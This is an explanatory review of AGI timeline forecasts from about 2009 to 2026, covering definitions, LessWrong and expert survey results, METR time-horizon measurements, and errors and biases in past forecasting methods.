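# AGI timeline forecasts before and after 2020: what was predicted, why the dates moved, and how to judge them

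## What was being forecast

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive work, will exist. Academics, bloggers and professional forecasters have published timelines as opinion polls, mathematical models, betting markets and written scenarios. Around 2010, many people who followed AI safety (the effort to keep advanced AI from causing harm) expected human-level AI near or after 2050. Most published forecasts moved earlier after 2020, and by late 2026 some forecasters expected AI that outperforms top experts in 2027 or 2028. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found the same shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, but also found significant limitations in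 all of these methods.

Forecasters attached their dates to several different events, and many of them gave odds spread over many years. AGI may have come, or be about to come, decades earlier than forecast, but nobody can test that by subtracting one year in these figures from another.

### The events

AGI has no settled test. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), Musser describes how a few unfashionable researchers used the term in the 1990s and company leaders later took it up, often to mean something well above human level. Musser separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google counts those early models as AGI because they were general. Other pioneers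 of the field do not yet count even the models of 2026.

Pollsters needed a more precise definition. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) ran a small poll at a conference in Oxford, reported in *Machine Intelligence Survey*. They asked about a machine that could take over "virtually all cognitive tasks" from people, including work that calls for social skills, common sense or creativity in science. Because the definition covers only cognitive tasks, an AI that could do any desk job but could not wire a house would meet it.

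The same AI would fail the test for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term that AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, has used since 2016. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), HLMI exists when machines, without human help, can do every task better than human workers and at a lower cost. This includes physical tasks such as wiring a house, and it rules out an AI that equals the best lawyer but costs more than the lawyer's fee. Older forecasts use the same abbreviation for other events, so a chart that combined them all as "HLMI" would mix different predictions. Sandberg and Bostrom used it for their easier, purely cognitive event, and a later survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for a machine that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person.

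Full automation of labour (FAOL), also from the AI Impacts surveys, is the point when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than people. FAOL and HLMI seem to differ only in contrived cases, such as machines that beat humans at every existing job but still lose to them at a parlour game that nobody plays for a living. Those machines would meet FAOL but not HLMI. On that reading, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, but the surveyed researchers put it decades later, and Grace and colleagues could not establish why.

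Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the event happens when the machines could exist, whether or not any employer buys them. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as also requiring economic deployment, which contradicts the wording of the question. Language models largely drafted their text, and humans then checked it. Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their respondents may also have read FAOL as requiring deployment.

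The definition of transformative AI does depend on adoption. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Later forecasters often expressed this as a number, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. A machine that met the HLMI test but was never used outside the laboratory would not be transformative. Conversely, an AI that did only scientific research, and was very bad at negotiation or childcare, might set off a new industrial revolution without being AGI.

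The delay between a capability and its effects could be long or short. American factories took two to four decades after they first adopted electricity to show productivity gains across the sector. Software spreads faster than wiring, and OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had 100 million users within two months of its release. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

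The loosest target is the Singularity, used in the LessWrong surveys, which is roughly the point at which AI-driven change becomes too fast to predict. AI that remade the economy over sixty years, slowly enough for people to follow and plan for the changes, would be transformative but would not amount to a Singularity.

The forecasts of 2027 or 2028 that drew attention in late 2026 are for yet another event, AI that beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is more demanding than the Oxford event, so anyone who expects it by 2028 must also expect the Oxford event by then, at least 22 years earlier than a 2011 forecast of 2050.

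### Dates as points on a curve

A careful forecaster estimates the probability that AGI will have arrived by each year, rather than naming a single year. These probabilities form a curve that starts near zero and rises. People usually report three points on it, the dates by which they put the chance of arrival at 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% date is the median. The forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to arrive before that date as to arrive later or never, but need not think it especially likely to arrive in that particular year.

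In the Oxford poll, the median dates for human-level AI were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. Suppose one person held this view. She would put 10% of her probability on the years up to 2028, 40% on 2028 to 2050, 40% on the century after that, and 10% on later dates or never. Her cumulative probability would take 22 years to climb from 10% to 50% and another 100 to reach 90%, which the single figure "2050" doesn't show. If human-level AI arrived in 2027, she would be surprised, but only as much as by any other event she had given slightly less than a one-in-ten chance.

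Three details of the poll limit what we can conclude from its dates. Each date is the median of its own column of answers, so possibly nobody at the conference gave that exact set. Of the 35 people who replied, two thought the event impossible and three put the chance of its ever happening between 50% and 90%, so none of the five had a 90% date. The question also assumed that no global catastrophe would halt progress. The AI Impacts question on HLMI similarly assumes that science continues without major disruption, so if a war stopped research, the forecasts from both surveys would no longer apply, but they wouldn't have been proved wrong.

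### One person's doubt and many people's disagreement

Sandberg and Bostrom also reported how much the respondents differed. A quarter of the 50% dates were 2040 or earlier and a quarter were 2080 or later, with extremes of 2030 and 3050. These quartiles describe the spread of people's median dates. They don't mean that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI between 2040 and 2080, or that any respondent thought so.

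The spread of median dates across forecasters shows how much they disagree, not how unsure each of them is. If every forecaster gave the same three dates, 2028, 2050 and 2150, with 2050 as the median, both quartiles of the median dates would be 2050, although each forecaster would be unsure across more than a century. In the opposite case, each forecaster is certain, but of a different year. The blog Slate Star Codex described a survey of AI experts that partly fits this second case. The average pointed to 2062, but several of the experts thought strong AI practically certain by 2035, while others gave it a chance of 20% or less by 2100.

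Averaging combines the two kinds of spread. Grace and colleagues took three pairs of a year and a probability from each researcher and fitted a gamma distribution to them, which is a smooth curve that starts at zero and has a long right tail. They then averaged the curves year by year. If one forecaster is sure AGI will arrive in 2030 and another is sure it will arrive in 2100, their average jumps to 50% in 2030 and stays there until 2100, though neither expects it to arrive in between. A wide average curve may therefore come from uncertain individuals, confident ones who disagree with each other, or some of both.

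Survey reports often print another band around the average, which shows how precisely the sample estimates the typical respondent's view. This band narrows as more people reply. It was narrower in the 2023 AI Impacts survey than in the 2022 one, and Grace and colleagues warn that this was because the sample was larger, not because the researchers' predictions had converged.

### LessWrong

Several of the early forecasts come from readers of LessWrong, a forum and group blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009. An old About page describes it as a community for "the study of human rationality", with a side interest in technology and the long-term future of humanity. LessWrong was connected to AI from the start through Yudkowsky, who had founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. According to *History of Less Wrong*, by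 Deku-shrub, Worley and colleagues, he had tried and failed to teach clearer reasoning on an earlier mailing list, and largely stopped posting there to work on AI safety research.

People who came to the site for essays on probability and bias, or for Yudkowsky's popular Harry Potter fan fiction, also met his arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. That is probably the main reason they were among the first sizeable groups to discuss AI risk, some years before Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought it to a wider public in 2014. The site was also an obvious place to ask for dates, because it was devoted to stating beliefs as probabilities. The readership was large enough to poll, and 1,636 people answered a survey in 2013, during what Deku-shrub and colleagues identify as the site's busiest years. These readers were not a representative sample, because they had selected themselves,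 partly through an interest in advanced AI.

### Time horizons, and AI from 2020 to 2026

Much of the recent argument over timelines turns on a measure called the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of the results, sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, in which the chance of success *p* falls as the human time *t* rises:

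*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* ln *t*))

The numbers *a* and *b* differ from model to model. The 50% horizon is the *t* at which *p* equals one half, which is e^(*a*/*b*).

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the AI works alone; the AI usually finishes much faster. It also doesn't mean that the AI can do whatever an employee does in two hours, because the tasks are tidy, a program can check the results, and the human times are for newcomers who lack a regular employee's background. The 50% success rate also averages over uneven results. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of around that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

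Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This steady doubling does not imply steady progress in underlying ability, because some doublings are harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian re-analysed 228 tasks and found that a 30-minute task is barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

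In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text fluently and answer short questions, but not carry out a long piece of work. ChatGPT followed in late 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. By 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours late that year. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Within two months Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In September OpenAI released Astra and announced that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. METR then added longer and more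 open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress remained exponential on some work but was weaker where success takes judgment. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported tests of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

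As of December 2026, the Oxford poll's 10% date has not yet arrived, and its median date is 24 years away. If the event Sandberg and Bostrom described has not happened yet, none of the poll's three dates has been proved wrong, and the case against them rests on newer forecasts that could also be mistaken. If it has happened, the median was at least 24 years too late, and a forecaster who held those three dates would have given such an early arrival slightly less than a 10% chance.

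## What LessWrong readers expected, 2009 to 2023

In 2011, the median LessWrong reader expected the Singularity in 2080, while the median date for human-level AI in that year's Oxford poll was 2050. By the end of 2023, the readers' median was 2040. Some readers probably changed their minds, but most of the people who answered in 2023 had not been readers in 2011. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what would count as a Singularity.

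### The dates

Scott Alexander, author of Slate Star Codex, ran the LessWrong surveys of 2009 and 2011 to 2014, and other volunteers ran the later ones. Anyone who found the online form could fill it in. It covered age, work, politics and beliefs about subjects such as God and aliens. It also included a question that the 2023 organiser printed as "By what year do you think the singularity will occur?"

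| Survey | People who took it | Median Singularity year | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 2067 | — |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 2080 | 2050 to 2150 |
| 2012 | 1,195 | not in the published summary | — |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 2090 | 2060 to 2150 |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 2090 | 2060 to 2150 |
| 2023 | 558 | 2040 | 2033 to 2060 |
| 2024 | 279 | 2040 | 2032 to 2060 |

In 2012, too, Alexander asked for a date, but he left the answers in the raw data. In the table's surveys from 2013 onwards, between 71% and 78% of participants gave a date. In 2023, 397 of 558 did.

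The means are useless because a few extreme answers distort them. In 2009, one person's answer of 100,000 AD raised the mean to 9,899. In 2013, some people filled the whole box with nines, and the mean was about 167 billion. When Alexander deleted past dates and answers of more than four digits, the mean fell to 2150, while the median moved by one year, to 2089.

Forecasts first moved later. The median date in Alexander's *2011 Survey Results* was 13 years later than in 2009. Only 166 people took the 2009 survey, and if their answers were as scattered as those of 2011, chance could explain much of the difference. Alexander found that most of the other answers had barely changed since 2009, although the sample was more than six times larger. He took this as a sign that the surveys measured the prevailing opinion on the site rather than the views of whoever happened to reply.

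The large change came after 2014. About a quarter of the answers in 2013 and 2014 were 2060 or earlier, compared with about three quarters in 2023. The table can't show when the median fell because it leaves out four surveys from the years between, which had 3,083 respondents in 2016, about 300 in 2017, 61 in 2020 and 186 in 2022. The "2022" label is also misleading for anyone who wants to know whether readers' forecasts changed before ChatGPT. The organiser published that survey on 30 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, according to LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of posts on the subject.

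Sceptics sometimes suspect AI forecasters of choosing dates just before their own deaths, a pattern known as the Maes-Garreau law. One reader checked this against the 2011 answers. The median respondent was 25 and could expect to live until about 2061, 19 years before the median date given for the Singularity. The 2023 answers don't fit the pattern either, because the median respondent was 29 and would be only about 46 in 2040.

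### The test for anchoring

Some readers thought the 2011 form had made the dates later. An earlier question asked how likely humanity was to reach 2100 without a catastrophe that killed more than 90% of people. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring, so the mention of 2100 might have drawn the Singularity dates towards that year.

Alexander changed the order of the questions after 104 responses and used a t-test to check whether the mean answers before and after differed by more than chance would explain. He found no significant difference, and the slight trend was in the opposite direction from what anchoring would produce. This is some evidence against a large effect, but the test could easily have missed a modest one, because the first group was small and Alexander himself called the mean useless for this question. Unless he removed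 the extreme answers first, a few absurd dates would have hidden a real difference of ten or twenty years.

Anchoring on 2100 can't explain much of the later fall in the median. The draft of the 2023 survey still had a question about surviving to 2100, but the median that year was 2040.

### Regulars and newcomers

Another reader used the 2011 data to test whether committed members of the site answered differently, and gave each respondent a commitment score. The score combined karma (the points that users award each other for posts and comments), time in the community, and how much the respondent had read of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. Among 822 respondents, those with higher scores gave earlier Singularity dates and were more likely to give a date at all. They also more often named hostile AI as the most likely cause of a global catastrophe.

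The link between being a regular and giving earlier dates was significant at the 1% level, but only after the analyst cut off the extreme answers. The analysis covered about two dozen questions, so one false positive at that threshold would not be very surprising, but this result is unlikely to be a fluke. The analyst did not say how many years earlier the regulars' dates were.

Reading the site may have persuaded people that AI was coming sooner, or people who already thought so may have stayed and read more. In 2013 Alexander and a colleague searched about 800 correlations and found nothing interesting connected with time in the community, which they took as a hint that the site doesn't change people's views. However, they searched only numerical answers, which left out how much of the Sequences people had read, and they used a much stricter threshold, so they could have missed an effect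 like the one found in 2011.

The median Singularity date depends on what share of survey respondents are committed readers. The share who had read almost all of the Sequences rose from 23% in 2011 to 38% in 2023. If committed readers still expected the Singularity sooner than others did, this increase alone would have made the 2023 median somewhat earlier.

### AI and expert work

In the 2023 survey, readers were also asked by what year AI would "be able to do intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do". The median of the 425 answers was 2030, with quartiles of 2026 and 2035. This question is closer to AGI than the Singularity question is, and people often quote 2030 as the readers' AGI forecast.

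The question's wording is too weak for that. As published, it doesn't require AI to do *all* of an expert's intellectual tasks, or to do them as well as the expert. Experts draft letters and summarise documents, and GPT-4 could do both in 2023. Thirty-one people answered 2023 or earlier, and some argued that OpenAI's GPT models could already do such tasks. The organiser conceded that they had a point. Before the survey opened, contributors had discussed two versions that included the word "all", and either would have made 2023 very hard to defend.

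Deleting the 31 early answers leaves the median at 2030 and moves the lower quartile only from 2026 to 2027. But someone who answered 2025 or 2028 may also have been thinking of only some expert tasks. A question about all expert tasks would presumably have produced a later median.

In the same survey, readers gave a median probability of 60% that OpenAI would release GPT-5 to the public before the end of 2024. OpenAI released it in August 2025. Readers were somewhat too optimistic about the pace, but a single miss is weak evidence, particularly when it depended partly on what OpenAI chose to call its next model.

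Readers of LessWrong, a site devoted to putting numbers on beliefs, had a mixed record of judging their own accuracy on trivia. In 2012, those who were about 50% sure they knew the statistician Thomas Bayes's birth year to within 20 years were right only 17% of the time. In 2014, across ten questions, accuracy rose by about nine percentage points for every ten-point rise in confidence, close to the ideal of ten. Good calibration on trivia, where people soon learn the right answer, may not carry over to forecasts about a technology that nobody has built.

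### Did anyone change their mind?

Each survey covered only the readers who chose to take it. In 2023, 64.6% of respondents said they had never taken an earlier survey. Some of them may have been long-standing readers who had skipped the earlier surveys, so time in the community is a better measure of how many were new. The median respondent had been in the community for five years, and only about a quarter had been there for ten years or more. Roughly three quarters of the 2023 respondents had therefore not yet found the site in 2013, when the median forecast was 2090.

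Turnover probably doesn't explain the whole fall. If no veterans had changed their minds since 2013, a quarter of them would still have expected the Singularity by 2060. For three quarters of all the 2023 answers to be 2060 or earlier, about 92% of the newer readers would then have had to give such a date. That level of agreement is very high, though not impossible. It is more likely that some veterans also moved to earlier dates, since otherwise none of them revised their forecasts even after seeing GPT-3 and GPT-4.

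The newer readers were also more likely to work on or study AI. People who did so made up 2.9% of respondents in 2013 and 15.6% in 2023. By then the site had so much material on AI safety that the organiser asked whether that material had been good for the world. People who came to LessWrong for it probably expected powerful AI sooner than those who had come for essays on bias or a Harry Potter story.

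Readers' views on cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, hardly changed, however. The mean probability they gave that it would work for an average person frozen today was 21.1% in 2011 and 22.8% in both 2013 and 2023. Most of the readership changed in those years, so the new readers were not simply more excitable about the future, and whatever brought the Singularity dates forward was more specific to AI. Readers responding to progress in the field would explain this, but so would the site attracting people who already took AI seriously, and the figures fit both explanations equally well.

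Answers from people who doubted that there would ever be a Singularity are also hard to interpret. Suppose a reader gave it a 30% chance by 2060, another 20% by 2200, 10% after that, and 40% never. If it does happen, it is as likely to come by 2060 as later, so she could reasonably answer 2060. But her total probability doesn't reach 50% until 2200, so she could just as reasonably answer 2200. In a 2011 discussion of the survey, one respondent reported adding up the probabilities year by year until they reached 50%, and another had assumed that a Singularity would happen.

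For anyone who used the running total, the date depends both on when they expected a Singularity and on how likely they thought it was to happen at all. If the reader in the example ruled out "never" and scaled up her other probabilities to match, her answer would move from 2200 to 2060, although her view of when a Singularity would come, if it came at all, had not changed.

A reader who later collected the figures noted that the latest survey, apparently the one from 2012, had told people to assume that a Singularity would happen. That should have produced earlier dates, but the 2013 median was ten years later than the 2011 one, so if the instruction was still in place in 2013, its effect was too small to see. An instruction already in place by 2013 also couldn't explain a fall after 2014.

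### The Effective Altruism Forum poll

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it overlaps heavily with LessWrong. In 2023, 28% of the LessWrong respondents said they were members and another 35% answered "sorta". *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, a post on the movement's main forum, repeated the two LessWrong questions for its users. The poll can be dated to 2025 because one commenter calculated that 133 years from then would be 2158, and another user had linked to the post by 23 December.

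Forum users' median was 2035 for AI that can do experts' intellectual tasks, which the pollster labelled AGI, and 2038.5 for the Singularity. The AGI date is five years later than in the LessWrong answers of 2023, and the Singularity date is a year and a half earlier. The polls were about two years apart and used different methods, so these differences don't show how the two communities differ. Forum users chose one of 21 points on a scale that ran from 2026 to 2300, followed by "later" and "never". The gaps between the points widened after 2030, and the pollster estimated that a continuous scale would have put the AGI median at about 2034.

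The pollster asked for the year that the event was equally likely to fall before or after. The scale also included "never", so people who thought a Singularity unlikely had a clear answer, which removed much of the ambiguity in the LessWrong question.

The event was still vaguely defined. The pollster mentioned several definitions, including explosive economic growth and a point beyond which nobody can predict the future. One commenter took it to mean physical resources doubling at least once a year, and thought this would come years after AGI because robotics would take time to master. Someone who meant the point beyond which nobody can predict could agree with all of that and still give a much earlier date.

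A third question asked when the world would "get crazy", for example through mass unemployment or political unrest. The pollster compared medians and found that people expected this about one year after AGI, but matching each person's answers gave a gap of about three years. The ten years between the two LessWrong medians therefore can't be read as the delay a typical reader expected between expert-level AI and the Singularity.

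These medians probably come from few votes, since a companion poll on whether to pause AI drew only 39. The pollster also suspected that people who work on AI were more likely to take part and expected AGI sooner. If so, the movement as a whole would have given later dates.

One commenter objected to asking for a median. The commenter argued that nobody has shown that people can predict when scientists will solve a fundamental research problem, so an estimate may be no better than a random number. Two draws from a random number generator gave 2158 and 2083, and the commenter saw no way to choose between them. Yet the commenter also put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at far less than one in 10,000. Someone with no idea when AGI would arrive could not so confidently rule it out within a decade.

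## Early named forecasters and conference polls

Few of the LessWrong readers who answered the early surveys worked on AI. Some of the researchers and writers they read had already published their own dates for AGI, ranging from about 2010 to more than two centuries away. Small polls between 2009 and 2013 had medians from 2035 to 2050. These polls are the best evidence for the claim that everyone expected AGI around mid-century, but many of their respondents had chosen to work on AGI. A wider academic audience in 2006 was much more doubtful.

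### Legg, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Hanson

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had predicted since 1999 that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. In a blog post at the end of 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he replaced the single year with a probability distribution that still peaked at 2025 but had a mean of 2028, because he gave some weight to the 2030s. He put 90% of his probability between 2018 and 2036. He also predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived when it did.

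Legg expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that computing power would no longer be the obstacle, which left the algorithms. Neuroscientists had found that the brain learns from rewards in much the same way as some machine-learning programs do, which suggested to him that AGI designers were already using some of the right components. Nobody understood the cortex nearly as well, but Legg guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would build something that could do its job, using methods such as deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning.

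Carl Shulman, who also wrote about AI risk, objected to Legg's confidence. Other people with similar knowledge, including the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, gave very different dates, so Shulman thought Legg needed to explain the disagreement before putting 90% on an 18-year window. Legg answered that very few people followed neuroscience, AGI and trends in computing together, and that those he had asked roughly agreed with him. He admitted that this was probably a biased sample. People may follow all three subjects because they already expect AGI soon.

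Legg's range soon widened. In an interview with Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong contributor, he put the chance of AGI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His 2009 distribution had implied at least a 90% chance by 2036, so his 90% date was now at least 14 years later, although his central estimate had hardly moved. At the end of 2011 he also predicted that within eight years there would be an "impressive proto-AGI" that had learnt basic vision, hearing, movement and language. Some LessWrong readers later thought that Gato, a 2022 DeepMind system, roughly matched this description, about three years late.

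The inventor Ray Kurzweil named a similar date. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, quote his "key (and consistent)" prediction that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass as human in conversation. He put the Singularity, a much larger event, in 2045, so 2029 is the better date to compare with forecasts of AGI.

Yudkowsky's early dates were even sooner. In a 2001 version of his essay *Staring into the Singularity*, he gave 2005 as a target rather than a projection, and thought he would have a reasonable chance of meeting it with $100 million a year. Elsewhere he said his real guess was 2008 to 2015, which he had widened to 2005 to 2020 to allow for error. He later told readers to treat anything he had written in or before 2001 as the work of a different person, and moved to a much broader range of dates. By 2021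 he was refusing to name particular years because he thought doing so was bad for clear thinking.

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) reports that the economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI researchers how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. About half said 5% to 10% of the way, and hardly anyone whose subfield was still short of human level gave a higher figure. At those rates, the full distance would take 200 to 400 years. A subfield already a third of the way there would need about 130 more years at the faster rate.

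Hanson's method has the advantage that researchers probably know more about their field's past than its future, but the result depends on the pace of progress staying the same. Only one of the six people who commented on the pace thought progress was speeding up, and their observations could not account for later changes. Hanson also extrapolated from a small, casual sample and, unlike Legg, did not attach odds to his figure.

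### The polls of 2009 to 2013

| Poll | Who answered | Response rate | Event | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 | unknown | AI passes a Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 | about 41% | AI can replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel's interviews, 2011–12 | 37, of whom 20 gave all three dates | unknown | AI roughly equals humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
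| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | AI can do most human professions as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Kruel's interviewees gave the earliest median, and his question explains at least part of this. It asked about AI's ability in only four technical fields, and it told them to assume favourable political and economic conditions and no catastrophe. Many of them also worked on AGI. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* classifies 27 of the people who gave usable answers, ten of them as AGI researchers.

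The AGI-09 dates come from a conference in Washington for people working directly on AGI. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, report that 17 of the 21 participants were doing AI research. Some participants asked which version of the Turing test to consider. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the researchers who ran it recommended an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might get through a five-minute one with tricks. The participants' median dates were 2030 for AI that could pass a third-grade school exam and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel prize. They disagreed about which milestones would come first. One argued that Nobel-level science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine would have to hide its superior abilities to pass as human.

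Most participants in the AGI-09 poll also doubted that money would help much. When Goertzel and colleagues asked them to imagine an extra $100 billion a year for AGI research, their dates moved by only a few years. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and several feared that so much money would slow the work. They had little reason to understate the value of funding, since they would have received some of it.

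The Oxford poll gave the latest dates of the four, although many of its respondents were already interested in AGI. Some of them seem to have been imagining a different technology from the one that later changed forecasters' minds. Sandberg and Bostrom asked which milestone would mean that human-level AI was less than five years away, and several people named the emulation of an animal's brain, such as a mouse's, a dog's or a monkey's. Separately, eight of 32 respondents thought the first human-level AI would most likely be a close copy of a human brain. Dates based on progress in brain scanning are of little use for predicting when a language model might reach human level.

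A month before IBM's Watson computer played two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the respondents also gave a median probability of 64.5% that it would win, which it did. This is slight evidence in their favour, but one game is almost no help in judging a forecast for 2050.

### Enthusiasts and everyone else

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups separately. The median 50% date was 2040 among attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford, 2048 among attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. The AGI attendees made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who replied, which probably explains much of why the combined median was also 2040.

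Quoting the survey's 2040 date as the view of leading AI researchers is therefore misleading. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists 2040 for the most-cited authors, but this looks like a copying error, because all three dates it gives for them are identical to the combined ones.

The medians also leave out everyone who answered "never". Only seven people gave that answer for the 50% date, but 28 did for the 90% date. The finding that experts were 90% sure of human-level AI by 2075 therefore excludes about a sixth of the sample.

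People who thought the subject was silly may not have replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this problem by pressing 28 people who had not replied, but only three answered. Two of the three were from the most-cited group and gave earlier dates than their peers, but three answers are too few to rule out a large bias in either direction.

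The gap was larger in Kruel's interviews, where the median was 2031 for AGI researchers and 2062 for other AI researchers, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Public statements since 2000 show a similar pattern, with medians of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else, according to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. The last two groups had only six people each, so their medians are very uncertain.

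One explanation is selection. People who expect AGI soon may be more likely to make a career of it. If so, AGI researchers would give earlier dates than other equally well-informed people, even if their work had taught them nothing about when AGI would arrive. They also speak publicly and answer polls out of proportion to their numbers. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts knew of targeted AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those targeted AGI researchers in particular. AI Impacts concluded that published forecasts were probably too early, by roughly decades.

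However, AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they know more, and AI Impacts acknowledged that it could not rule this out. Most published forecasts have since moved towards the AGI researchers' dates. Adding 20 years to the enthusiasts' forecasts to correct for selection would have moved them further from what most forecasters now expect.

The more sceptical academics appear in a 2006 poll at a Dartmouth College conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. Participants voted on the earliest date by which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results. Of 123 votes, 18% were for 2056 or earlier, 41% for later and 41% for never. The demanding standard of "every other aspect" may have made the voters more pessimistic, but it seems unlikely to account for all of the difference from the AGI-09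 median of 2040. Goertzel and colleagues nevertheless described the Dartmouth results as broadly in line with their own.

### A database of past predictions

The Singularity Institute (later MIRI) commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, or the 50% date when there was one. If someone predicted only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date without adjusting it.

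Armstrong and Sotala found that the predictions varied widely, with experts often fifty years apart. They had expected this, because people's judgement improves when they soon learn whether they were right, and AGI forecasters had received no such feedback. They also noted that progress from steady work is fairly predictable, while progress that needs a new insight is less so. Many forecasters extrapolated computer speeds without showing that speed was all AI needed. Legg considered computer speed and algorithms separately, but his date still depended on a guess about when someone would find the right algorithms.

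Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a *prediction* relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument, so an AI researcher who gave reasons could count as a non-expert. Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

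AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey results entered as one person's view, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI. It added some missing predictions, bringing the total to 65. Armstrong's median date stayed at 2030 after these changes. AI Impacts then reinterpreted each statement as the first year in which it implied AI was more likely than not, which gave a median of 2037.

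The second figure is too late if people thought AI was likely before the dates they stated. Someone who says AI will exist by 2060 may think it likely by 2035, but AI Impacts would record 2060. Even so, when AI Impacts compared these statements with polls of similar people, about half of the polls gave later dates, by roughly a decade overall. People who volunteer a prediction in public probably have something more exciting to say than people who answer a questionnaire.

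### Is AI always 20 years away?

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always about 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala found only partial support for this. Of their 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. The spreadsheet error doesn't affect this total, because it only moved people between groups. Armstrong later sorted the forecasters by occupation and found that even a wider range of 10 to 25 years held only 36% of predictions. The share was 54% among AGI researchers and 27% among other AI researchers.

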